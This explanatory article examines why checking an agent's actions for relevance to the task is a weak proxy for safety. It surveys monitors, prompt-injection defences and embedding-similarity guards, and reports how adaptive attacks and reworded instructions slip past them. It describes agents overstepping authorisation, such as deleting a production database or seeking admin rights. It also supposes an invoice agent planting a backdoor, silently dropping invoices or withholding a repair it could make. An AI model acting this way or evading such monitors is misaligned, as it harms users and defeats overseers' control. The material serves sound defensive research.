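# Why relevance to the task is a weak proxy for safe agent behaviour

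## Agents, monitors and what "relevant to the task" means

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, reading the result of each action and choosing the next. Agents repair code, sort mail, query databases and place orders, mostly while the user isn't watching. Developers therefore add checks, many of which allow an action if it serves the user's task. Such a check is easy to understand and stops the agent from doing something unrelated, but an action can serve the task and still do damage.

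### How an agent works

In an invented case, a company's nightly export of invoices to its accounting system starts to fail, and the finance manager asks an agent to repair it. The agent can read and edit the export code and query the customer records behind the invoices. It also has an email tool for asking questions and reporting back.

The model receives the manager's request and a list of the available tools. It responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with certain arguments, the values the agent fills in. The first call might name a file-reading tool and give the location of last night's error log as its argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer's code or Anthropic's own runs the operation, rather than the model itself, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads the log and picks a next step, such as opening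 the file where the error arose. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle, which ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another call.

Much of the risk in a tool call comes from its arguments. An email to the finance manager and an email to a stranger use the same tool and may differ only in the recipient field. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats choosing a tool and filling in its arguments as separate steps to check, because an agent may be allowed to use a tool but not with certain arguments.

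### What a monitor can read, and when it can act

A monitor is any program, model or person that inspects an agent's behaviour and can flag or block it. It may use text, meaning the user's request and whatever the agent writes, including its reasoning. It may also use the tool calls and their arguments, the data (where a value came from and where it is going), or the changes an action makes to files and records.

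A monitor cannot check a property that its input leaves out. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) turns this into a formal condition on what a monitor's view of a run must retain, and it separates attempted actions from their effects. A command to delete a table may fail because the agent lacks permission, and a call to run the tests may empty the same table if the tests are badly written. A list of tool names would not show either outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how to record what agents do, that a log of calls shows which tool the agent used but not whether the call was necessary or consistent with the user's goal.

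But more input can make a monitor worse. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor for the company's coding agent receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its designers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not argue the monitor into a bad decision, and they removed tool results because these often contain hostile text. When they put both back, the monitor did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. With both removed, however, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

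When a monitor checks an action matters as much as what information it receives. Wang and colleagues distinguish checks before execution, which decide whether a call should go ahead, from checks during execution, which follow data and changes as they happen, and checks afterwards, which inspect the record and the side effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* divides the loop more finely, into seven points from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. The crucial point is when a call leaves the system, because until then a monitor can refuse it. Afterwards someone has to undo the action, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Existing systems most often place their check at the moment the call leaves, although little information about the agent's intention is available there.

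Anthropic's monitor checks actions before they are executed. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews actions afterwards, though a faster version might one day check them in advance. A monitor can also do more than allow or block an action. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes reading a model's internal activity just before a tool call, then allowing the call, sending it for review, confining it to an isolated environment, or blocking it.

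People make poor monitors when they have to review many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, which looks like fatigue.

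### Four questions about one action

Being about the task, helping to complete it, being authorised by the user and being harmless are four different properties of an action. In ordinary work they tend to occur together, so it is easy to check for one and assume the other three.

An action is about the task if it concerns the same subject, and it helps with the task if it brings it closer to completion. A reader can judge both, at least roughly, by comparing the action with the request. Authorisation is harder to judge because it depends on what someone with the right to decide has allowed. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that inspecting the output alone cannot establish authorisation, because a command to delete a user's account reads the same whether or not anyone allowed the deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues,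 2026) points out that an agent may hold valid credentials but lack authority for the specific request. Harm depends on an action's effects, and an action the user allowed can still cause it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often these answers differ. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. Each task had one list of completion criteria and another of actions the user had not authorised, and a model judged every run against each list separately. Of 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) also overstepped. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software, completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped at similar rates whether the forbidden action carried a direct safety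 or privacy harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%).

The rate of one run in five does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task contained a known temptation and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. However, the judge checked only for oversteps on its list and would have missed any others. The finding that finishing the job is separate from staying within bounds is more robust.

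In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent which emails could be removed, and the agent archives and deletes some without being told to. The emails were unimportant, so the overstep did no material damage. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a destructive case, in which an agent asked to fix a storage overflow deletes the production database. The agent is still working on the storage problem when it does this. The table compares these two cases with some variations on the invoice repair.

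| Action | About the task? | Helps complete it? | Authorised? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the date format in the export code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looks up public holidays, because the export fails only on those days | Seems not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads the release notes of an unrelated program, then carries on | No | No | Yes | No |
| Archives unimportant mail when the user wanted only suggestions | Yes | No | No | No direct harm |
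| Deletes the production database to free storage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emails the export to the address the manager gave, which now belongs to a former employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copies payroll files to a public website during the invoice repair | No | No | No | Yes |

A monitor that checked only whether an action was related to the task would correctly stop the payroll leak, but it would also stop the holiday lookup and allow both the database deletion and the misdirected export. The wording of real relevance checks varies a good deal, and some builders have noticed the problem. Anthropic instructs its monitor to decide whether the user authorised an action, "not just an action related to the user's goal".

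### Relevance as a proxy, and how to score a monitor

A proxy measure is something observable that stands in for something harder to observe. Doctors use body temperature as a proxy for infection, but it misses infected patients who don't run a fever. Relevance to the task is a proxy for safety. It works when harmful actions take the agent off its task, but it carries little information when those actions concern the same subject as the task.

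We can judge whether a proxy is good enough by counting its errors. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 tool calls, 4 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 3 of the harmful calls and 4 of the 16 harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of harmful calls that the monitor flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless calls that it flags: 4 of 16, or 25%.
- Precision is the share of flagged calls that really are harmful: 3 of 7, or about 43%.

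Many monitors give each call a suspicion score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a call is flagged. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful call scores higher than a random harmless one. Here there are 4 × 16 = 64 pairs of one harmful and one harmless call, and if the harmful call scores higher in 52 of them, the AUROC is 52/64, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that harmful calls tend to score lower than harmless ones.

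Precision depends on how rare harm is. Keep the 4 harmful calls, raise the harmless ones to 1,600, and leave the monitor as it was. Recall and the false alarm rate do not move, but the monitor now raises 400 false alarms to find 3 harmful calls, and precision drops below 1%. Real deployments are closer to this second situation. Over five months and tens of millions of runs, SecurityBrief reported, OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level from real use. (Those are counts of what the monitor noticed, so they cannot reveal how much it missed.)

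Reducing a monitor's false alarms can also lower its recall. The first stage of Anthropic's monitor is a quick filter that flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. A slower second stage cut this to 0.4%, but recall on 52 real cases of overreach fell from about 93% to 83%. The recall figures are rough because there were so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

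### Where on-task harm comes from

On-task harm is harm done by an action or output that serves, or appears to serve, the assigned task. Its cause may be an outside attacker, someone who tampered with the model before deployment, the model's own aims, or an error.

The attacker usually uses prompt injection, planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In the invoice case, a customer could type such text into the notes field of their own record. Some instructions that an agent picks up while working are legitimate. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that agents have to learn from tool manuals and often find out mid-task what else needs doing. They separate wanted from unwanted instructions by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

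In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) count an outside instruction as an injection only if the resulting action fails to serve the user's task, so an agent may use the oven temperature given on a recipe website. They then describe a cooking assistant that is ordering ingredients and obeys a line on the website telling it which payment card to use. The purchase serves the task, but they call it a violation because only the user may choose the card. Yet their formal rule on sources permits an unauthenticated instruction whenever the action serves the task, so that rule by itself would allow the payment.

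Harm without an attacker is at least as pressing. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Anthropic describes two incidents from its own offices in which its monitor stopped an agent that was trying to do what someone had asked. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The other was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to obtain a role with full administrative control.

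The invoice agent could go wrong in a similar way, or misbehave on purpose. It could fix the fault in the export code and, in the same edit, add a backdoor, a hidden way in for anyone who knows about it. It could ask the accounting software's supplier for help, which is sensible, but paste customers' bank details into the message. It could get the export running again but make it silently drop a few invoices each month. Or it could find the cause, withhold a repair it is able to make, and report that it can't fix the problem.

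## How relevance checks judge an agent's actions

A monitor that checks relevance compares each of the invoice agent's actions with the finance manager's request and stops any that don't serve it. If the monitor used a list of forbidden actions instead, whoever wrote the list would have to foresee every way the repair might go wrong.

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest statement of this idea. It defends against prompt injection by asking "Does this serve the intended tasks?" instead of "Is this harmful?" Jia, Qin and colleagues reasoned that an attacker can make an instruction look harmless, but it will still depart from what the user wanted. In one of their examples, a user asks how to prepare a single dish on a menu, and text in the menu's footer tells the assistant to give instructions and costs for every dish. A filter for dangerous content would have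 little reason to block this text, but following it would expose information nobody requested and increase the user's bill.

### Task Shield step by step

Task Shield works on task instructions, which are any directives that could guide the agent. They can come from the user, the agent's own plans and tool calls, or text that a tool returns. When the user sends a message, a language model extracts every instruction in it, including nested ones, and rewrites questions as instructions. These instructions form the user task set. If the finance manager asked for a repair and an explanation, the set would contain two instructions.

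Task Shield then compares each later instruction with that set, using a relation called ContributesTo. An instruction contributes to a user task if it helps achieve the task's goal, given the conversation so far. An instruction is aligned if it contributes to at least one user task.

A plain yes or no proved too rigid for steps that help only indirectly, so a language model gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. An essential step gets 1. Checking which meeting rooms are free scores high when the user wants to book one, although the check books nothing. Searching recent files for a budget that the user wants to share gets a middling score, because the search may fail. Task Shield adds up the scores for an instruction across all *n* user tasks:

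C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

It flags the instruction only if the total is zero (or, in the published pseudocode, no higher than a small threshold). With invented scores, the invoice repair might look like this:

| Action | Repair the export | Explain the fault | Total | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads last night's error log | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | No |
| Emails the manager an explanation | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
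| Looks up public holidays | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| Copies payroll files to a public website | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This rule is lenient. No score can be negative, so nothing an action does can lower its total. The total is zero only when every score is zero, so an action that helps slightly with one task passes just as an essential one does. With a threshold above zero, a long request also makes passing easier, because small scores from many tasks can add up.

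The check does partly cover arguments. Jia and colleagues instruct the scoring model to give a tool call 0 if its arguments are inconsistent with the request, such as when the user asks to email Alice and the agent emails Bob. This works best when the request names the right value, and the finance manager is unlikely to have specified an address for the accounting software's supplier.

When Task Shield flags a tool call, it blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation and a reminder of the user's tasks. The agent can then try again. Task Shield passes on flagged text from tools with a warning, because the text may contain instructions the user wants followed, as when a user says "complete my to-do list".

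### Why it worked on AgentDojo

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated travel, office, banking and Slack tasks while reading material that contains injections. The strongest of the three attacks they tried presented the attacker's instruction as urgent. Without a defence, an agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 47.69% of cases and completed the user's task in 50.08%. With Task Shield, it carried out the attacker's task in 2.07% of cases and completed the user's task in 69.79%.

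Task completion rose because the agent stopped abandoning the user's work. On the office tasks, completion went from 24.17% to 62.50%, the same rate as without an attack. Another defence, a classifier that looked for injected text, cut attack success to 7.95%, but the agent completed only 21.14% of the users' tasks with it.

These figures are dated, since GPT-4o is from May 2024, and they come from one run per task on one benchmark, but the reason for the success still matters. AgentDojo combines user tasks with injected tasks from the same setting and does not tailor the attack to the request. A user might want a document summarised while the injected task is to make a payment, and a competent model can easily tell that the payment does not help with the summary.

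Jia and colleagues' results by setting fit this explanation, although they did not measure how unrelated the injected tasks were. Under Task Shield, attacks succeeded 6.25% of the time in banking and at most 1.43% of the time in each of the other three settings. Users and attackers in the banking tasks often both want a payment made, which leaves less difference for the check to detect. Writing an injection to fit the user's task would make the difference smaller still.

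### Relevance checks in products

OpenAI and Microsoft both offer developers a check of this kind. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail that compares each tool call with the user's goal before the call runs, then compares the returned data with the user's request. In its main example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent tries to look it up and also wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The guardrail stops the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. It also flags harmful operations that the user didn't request, such as deleting files. It does not flag "related actions that help accomplish the goal".

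OpenAI tested the guardrail on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, had an AUROC of 0.993 and a recall of 98.6% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none of the misaligned actions at that false alarm rate. The near-perfect scores reflect how different the misaligned conversations were from the rest. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a meeting scheduled and the agent also requests a list of bank accounts. According to OpenAI's newer documentation, the guardrail by default rejects the offending call and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, but a developer can make it halt the run instead.

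Microsoft's *Task Adherence* flags tool calls that depart from the user's goals, and tool inputs or outputs that don't suit the user's intent. It gives a reason for each finding and a signal developers can use to block the call or send it to a person. When Microsoft introduced the feature to developers, it listed blocking "unauthorized data access or transactions" among the benefits. Checking whether a call matches the user's intent can help with that, but it doesn't establish that the call is authorised.

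### DeAction, and the cost of a narrow view

Relevance is harder to check for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, because many of their actions are clicks at a pair of coordinates, and a single click rarely reveals its purpose. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) introduce DeAction, a check for such agents, and a benchmark of 2,264 actions that people labelled as aligned or misaligned.

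Ning and colleagues define an aligned action more strictly than Task Shield does. The action must serve the user's instruction rather than someone else's, have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and be something a reasonable observer could see as contributing to the task. Because of the condition on consequences, DeAction checks more than relevance. In one benchmark case, a user wants the subtitles removed from a video and saved as a file. The agent extracts them, then deletes the original video as if tidying up. Ning and colleagues count the deletion as misaligned, even though it is clearly related to the task.

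DeAction first runs a quick check that passes plainly necessary steps, such as opening the mail program to send an email. Less clear steps go to a slower analysis, where a language model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its outcome and compares it with the user's objective. The model reads short written summaries of the earlier steps, which worked better than screenshots and cost far less.

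With its best model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction reached a precision of 89.9% and a recall of 76.8%. Task Shield, adapted to the same benchmark and model, had a similar recall of 73.6% but a precision of 61.3%. Given the benchmark's mix of aligned and misaligned actions, these figures imply that DeAction raised false alarms on about 7% of the aligned actions and Task Shield on about 37%. The comparison is a little unfair to Task Shield, which was designed for text-based tool calls. DeAction's precision would also be much lower in ordinary use, because 44% of the benchmark's actions were misaligned. If only 1% were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%.

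DeAction found injections more easily than the agents' own mistakes. Ning and colleagues report a recall of about 90% for actions that followed malicious instructions, 74% for harm that the agent caused by itself, and 68% for harmless but irrelevant actions. (Those figures imply an overall recall of about 81%, not 76.8%, so they may come from a different configuration.)

In live tests on 50 high-risk tasks, DeAction cut attack success from 60% to 6% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For another agent, OpenCUA-72B, DeAction cut attack success from 32% to 2%, while Task Shield cut it to 22%. But DeAction also flagged 15.9% of steps on a set of ordinary tasks with no attacker, close to the 17.8% it flagged under attack. In some of those steps, the agent had probably strayed from its task. Task success barely fell, since agents could usually revise a flagged action and continue.

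Ning and colleagues traced DeAction's errors to several causes. In one case, the model was wrong about which menu a click would open. In another, it expected a click to change a document's formatting, but the click opened the print dialog. A third error came from the notion of relevance itself. A user had asked the agent to copy a code repository to their home folder, and the agent closed a file-manager window. DeAction flagged this as counterproductive because the window might have been useful. The human labellers had accepted it because the task needed a command line and closing the window cleared the way for one. A relevance check could make the same mistake with the public-holiday lookup in Section 1, and a stricter check would make it more often.

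### An intent check that leaves out the arguments

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a set of safeguards from Oracle for applications that may contain several agents, makes more limited use of relevance. One safeguard checks whether a proposed tool call advances the user's intended task. If the call clearly doesn't, MAS-Guard asks the user to confirm it. Ambiguous calls go through, and so do calls to tools that the developer has marked as read-only.

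The intent check covers the operation but not the values passed to it. The model that performs the check doesn't receive the current call's arguments in a separate field, although some values may appear in the earlier conversation. Kachuee and colleagues state that the check does not assess whether the arguments are correct or whether the destination is authorised. For the invoice agent, the check would cover whether emailing the supplier makes sense during the repair, but not whether the email should contain customers' bank details.

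MAS-Guard assigns such matters to other checks. The application's owner writes a charter for each agent that states its role, what it may do, and what kinds of information it may send or receive. Ordinary code enforces rules about message formats and which agents may communicate, while a language model judges whether the content of a message fits the charter. In one test, an assistant drafting a letter sent a reviewer an ordinary-looking draft that contained a made-up social security number. The checks inside the agent, including the intent check, let it through, but the charter check blocked it. The same happened in another test, when someone posing as a director expanded a request for one student's quiz into a demand for every student's records.

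In tests by Kachuee and colleagues across six benchmarks, attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 27.1% of the time without safeguards, 7.8% with only the checks inside the agent, and 5.1% once the model also compared messages with the charters. On a benchmark of private-data leaks, the charters cut the rate from 10.2% to 4.4%. The charters can also lead MAS-Guard to block harmless requests. It blocked one for collecting too much, even though the request asked only for fields that the charter allowed.

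### The case for relevance

The best argument for relevance checks is that they don't need a list of harms. Ning and colleagues point out that most guardrails depend on prewritten policies or known attack patterns, but agents also go wrong in ways that nobody thought to forbid. A relevance check can stop a strange action that nobody predicted, and it doesn't have to determine whether an attacker or the agent's own confusion caused it.

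A relevance check also takes little work to set up, because the user has already written the request. MAS-Guard's charters have to be written for each application and kept current, and any gap in them leaves unsafe behaviour unchecked. However, faults in the request carry over to the relevance check. If the manager writes only "sort out the invoices", a great many actions will contribute to that task.

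The user's request is also a useful standard because someone who plants text in a web page or database cannot change it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their whole argument on this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They think defences should check whether an action follows from the user's task, and that existing ones have mostly failed to enforce this. Those defences inspect the text the agent reads and decide whether it resembles an injection. The attacker controls that text and can keep rewording it, with the same goal, until the defence no longer recognises it.

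He and colleagues tested seven defences against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones, which revise the injection after seeing how the agent responds. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected for being vulnerable.

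Task Shield was not among the seven. He et al. dismiss it as a prompt that states the user's task without checking the next action, but in the published design a separate model call scores every tool call. Their experiments therefore don't show how well Task Shield would withstand an adaptive attacker, although Jia et al. themselves named adaptive attacks as a weakness.

Their own method, RETA, trains the agent to do the checking itself. First, a second model writes injections against an undefended agent. It gets a reward when an injection works, and a further reward when the strategy is unlike earlier ones, so that it doesn't just produce variations on one trick. The agent then trains on the successful injections, with rewards for refusing the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and reasoning properly before it acts. To reason properly, the agent has to identify any text meant to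 redirect it and show that its planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone.

Across six kinds of adaptive attack, RETA reduced average attack success on Qwen3-4B from 32.1% to 2.92%. The next best defence, MetaSecAlign, which is also trained, allowed 12.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap was much smaller, at 3.75% against 5.00%, or nine successful attacks against twelve in 240 runs each. RETA had little effect on task performance when there was no attacker. Under adaptive attack, however, Qwen3-4B completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2% with MetaSecAlign.

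The question alone probably doesn't explain these results, since most of the improvement came with more varied training attacks. The toughest adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time after training on fixed injections, 17.5% after training on more varied ones, and 7.5% after training with the full method, which included the reasoning and the separate rewards. Reasoning about the task did help in a simpler experiment, where adding it to the training examples lowered the same attack's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%.

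RETA's remaining failures are of two kinds. Sometimes the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. At other times it refused to use information from a tool even though the user's task depended on it. The rule that tool calls must follow from the user's task alone seems likely to encourage such refusals. An agent that followed the rule strictly would serve Jia and colleagues' user with the to-do list badly, because the request doesn't say what is on the list.

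This judgement takes time. OpenAI's guardrail typically needs about 1.5 seconds per check with its default model, and in live tests DeAction took about 7 seconds of an average 28-second step. A developer who finds that too slow can instead measure how similar the embeddings of the request and the action are. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text.

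## Similarity scores measure wording more than meaning

A check based on embeddings uses a trained model, called an encoder, to convert the user's request and the agent's action into embeddings, and passes the action if the two embeddings are similar enough. It doesn't need a judging model. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, timed a comparison of this kind at about 18 milliseconds, far less than a judging model takes.

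### Cosine similarity worked by hand

An embedding gives a direction in a space that usually has hundreds of dimensions. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards the same direction, so the angle between two embeddings can serve as a proxy for the difference in meaning. The usual measure is the cosine of that angle. For two embeddings *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

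Here ‖a‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder represents each text with only two numbers. It embeds the request "repair the invoice export" as (3, 4), "edit the export code" as (4, 3) and "order office chairs" as (4, −3). All three embeddings have length 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5.

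- Request and code edit: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.
- Request and chairs: (3 × 4 + 4 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 0, a right angle.

With a threshold of 0.60, the check passes the edit and blocks the chairs. Some developers instead use 1 − cosine, which they call semantic drift when it measures how far a text has moved from an earlier one. A drift limit of 0.40 is the same as a cosine threshold of 0.60.

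An encoder's training determines which texts it treats as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that an encoder trained to match paraphrases may not place a question near its correct answer, because the two can share few words. A request and the tool call that fulfils it may differ at least as much.

A fixed similarity threshold is also easier to pass with some encoders than with others. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, paired Reddit comments at random and found an average cosine of 0.111 with the encoder mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa, which had not been trained to compare sentences. A typical random pair would easily pass a threshold of 0.60 with DeBERTa. Text length affects the score too. When Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, the average cosine between them with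 BGE was 0.452, compared with 0.612 when they kept the first 150 words.

### Separating wording from decision

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited checks that apply a fixed threshold to the cosine similarity between two texts. Nine of the 11 candidates Frias read were such checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The audit focused on a drift guard in a production agent system, which is meant to detect whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction. It raises an alarm when the cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

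Such a guard is hard to test fairly because reversing an instruction usually changes only one or two words, while restating it in fresh words replaces nearly all of them. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. An encoder that registered only wording would therefore rate the reversals as the better match.

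Frias built four variants of each instruction, varying the decision and the wording independently to separate their influences. In this invented example, the original is "Never email bank details to the supplier", and the number after each variant is its word overlap with the original.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Never send bank details to the supplier (0.75) | Keep account numbers out of messages to vendors (0.07) |
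| **Opposite decision** | Always email bank details to the supplier (0.75) | Include account numbers when writing to vendors (0.08) |

Frias tested nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, on a total of 80 pairs made from 10 originals for each of two tasks. One task was to judge whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other was to judge whether a constraint had survived rewriting.

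Every configuration ranked close wording above distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000. With wording held constant, the AUROC for ranking the same decision above the opposite one ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The production guard's configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is no better than guessing.

Frias also simulated the test a developer would probably write, which compares close reversals with distant restatements. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the rest. An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than any faithful restatement did.

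*SAHOO* (2026), a safeguard for models that repeatedly improve their own answers, measures semantic drift from cosine similarity and lexical drift separately from word frequencies. Given these results, the two measures may partly count the same change twice.

### A guard that approved everything

Frias then gave the production guard 56 rewrites that broke the original instruction and 15 that preserved it. The guard flagged none of the 71. A developer who tested it only on faithful rewrites would have seen no false alarms. One of the broken rewrites changed an order to "withhold the study drug" from participants with chest tightness to "administer the study drug", and its cosine similarity to the original was 0.9608.

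Moving the threshold would hardly have helped. The broken rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two ranges almost coincide. Frias looked for the best possible threshold using the test answers themselves, and balanced accuracy still reached only 0.573 on one set of rewrites and 0.550 on the other. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed, and guessing gives 0.5.)

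The guard did worst on weakened obligations, where "must" became "should", with an AUROC of 0.000 on one set and 0.125 on the other. Altered quantities and units were next, at 0.160 and 0.067. The guard was close to chance on negation, the change people usually blame, at 0.433 and 0.442, and also on deleted constraints. Each type had few examples, so the exact figures could easily shift. But the ordering is worrying for an agent like the one repairing the invoice export, because "you must ask before sending customer data" and "you should ask before sending customer data" differ by one word, yet only the second leaves room to send the data without asking.

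Other researchers have found the same weaknesses with different encoders and texts. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those built on large language models scored 56%, and the older kind 51%.

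Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth scored the two equally. One encoder gave 0.94 to the negation and 0.82 to the paraphrase. This is a harsh example, though, and across many pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation about 77% of the time. Cao attributes the problem partly to how researchers define similarity, since the standard rating scale mainly measures whether two texts share a topic and its details. A small change affects the score even less in long texts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding differed by two words and had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised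 it to 0.98.

### What the better encoders can do

Frias's audit also contains the best evidence for embeddings. When reversals and paraphrases both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, the BGE encoder separated them with an AUROC of 0.900 on one task and 0.790 on the other. Another encoder, mxbai, scored 0.895 and 0.820. These embeddings do contain information about the decision, but the uneven wording of ordinary text obscures it.

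Frias nearly missed the effect of shared wording. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, and for a while this was going to be a headline result. But those reversals also shared far more words with the original than the restatements did. With wording matched, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

Turning that information into a working check is harder, because a fixed threshold can't adjust to how closely a pair is worded. The best thresholds for closely and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. Frias tried five thresholds from real software and vendors' advice on all nine configurations and both tasks. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525.

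### Repairs that failed, and some that might work

Frias tested the obvious repairs on two sets of rewrites, one of them written in a separate session without access to the other texts or the code. Replacing the encoder with mxbai gave a score of 0.485 on the original set and 0.433 on the separate one. A check that used both cosine similarity and word overlap scored 0.750 on the original set but only 0.533 on the separate one. Frias had predicted that this repair would work. It failed because the relation between wording and meaning changed with the writing session. Faithful rewrites had word overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the original set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the separate one. A third repair used a model that reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from the other. Its AUROC dropped from 0.831 to 0.533.

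In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to detect small changes in a sentence, using pairs like "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The encoders got better at recognising negation and changes of position, with less clear gains on swapped roles. But they got worse at finding relevant documents, by 8–9% for three small encoders and 40% for a larger one. Ralev and colleagues argue that a single embedding has to trade one ability against the other.

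They had more success with a small added model that compares every piece of one text with every piece of the other. It reliably gave altered sentences lower scores, but the test sentences came from the same synthetic collection as the training sentences. Given what happened to Frias's repairs, it would need a test on someone else's writing. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) proposes fine-tuning encoders on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. This could help with the guard's worst failures, because hedging includes changes such as "must" to "should".

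Frias's evidence is limited. Each cell of the design had only 10 pairs per task, one annotator labelled everything, and the texts were short software and clinical instructions generated by one model. The separate writing session was a fresh AI session rather than another person. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end, and compared instructions with other instructions rather than requests with tool calls. The guard clearly failed on those 71 rewrites, but the audit doesn't show how often similar guards fail elsewhere. Frias recommends testing each configuration on matched pairs before using it, and treating a cosine threshold as a check on wording.

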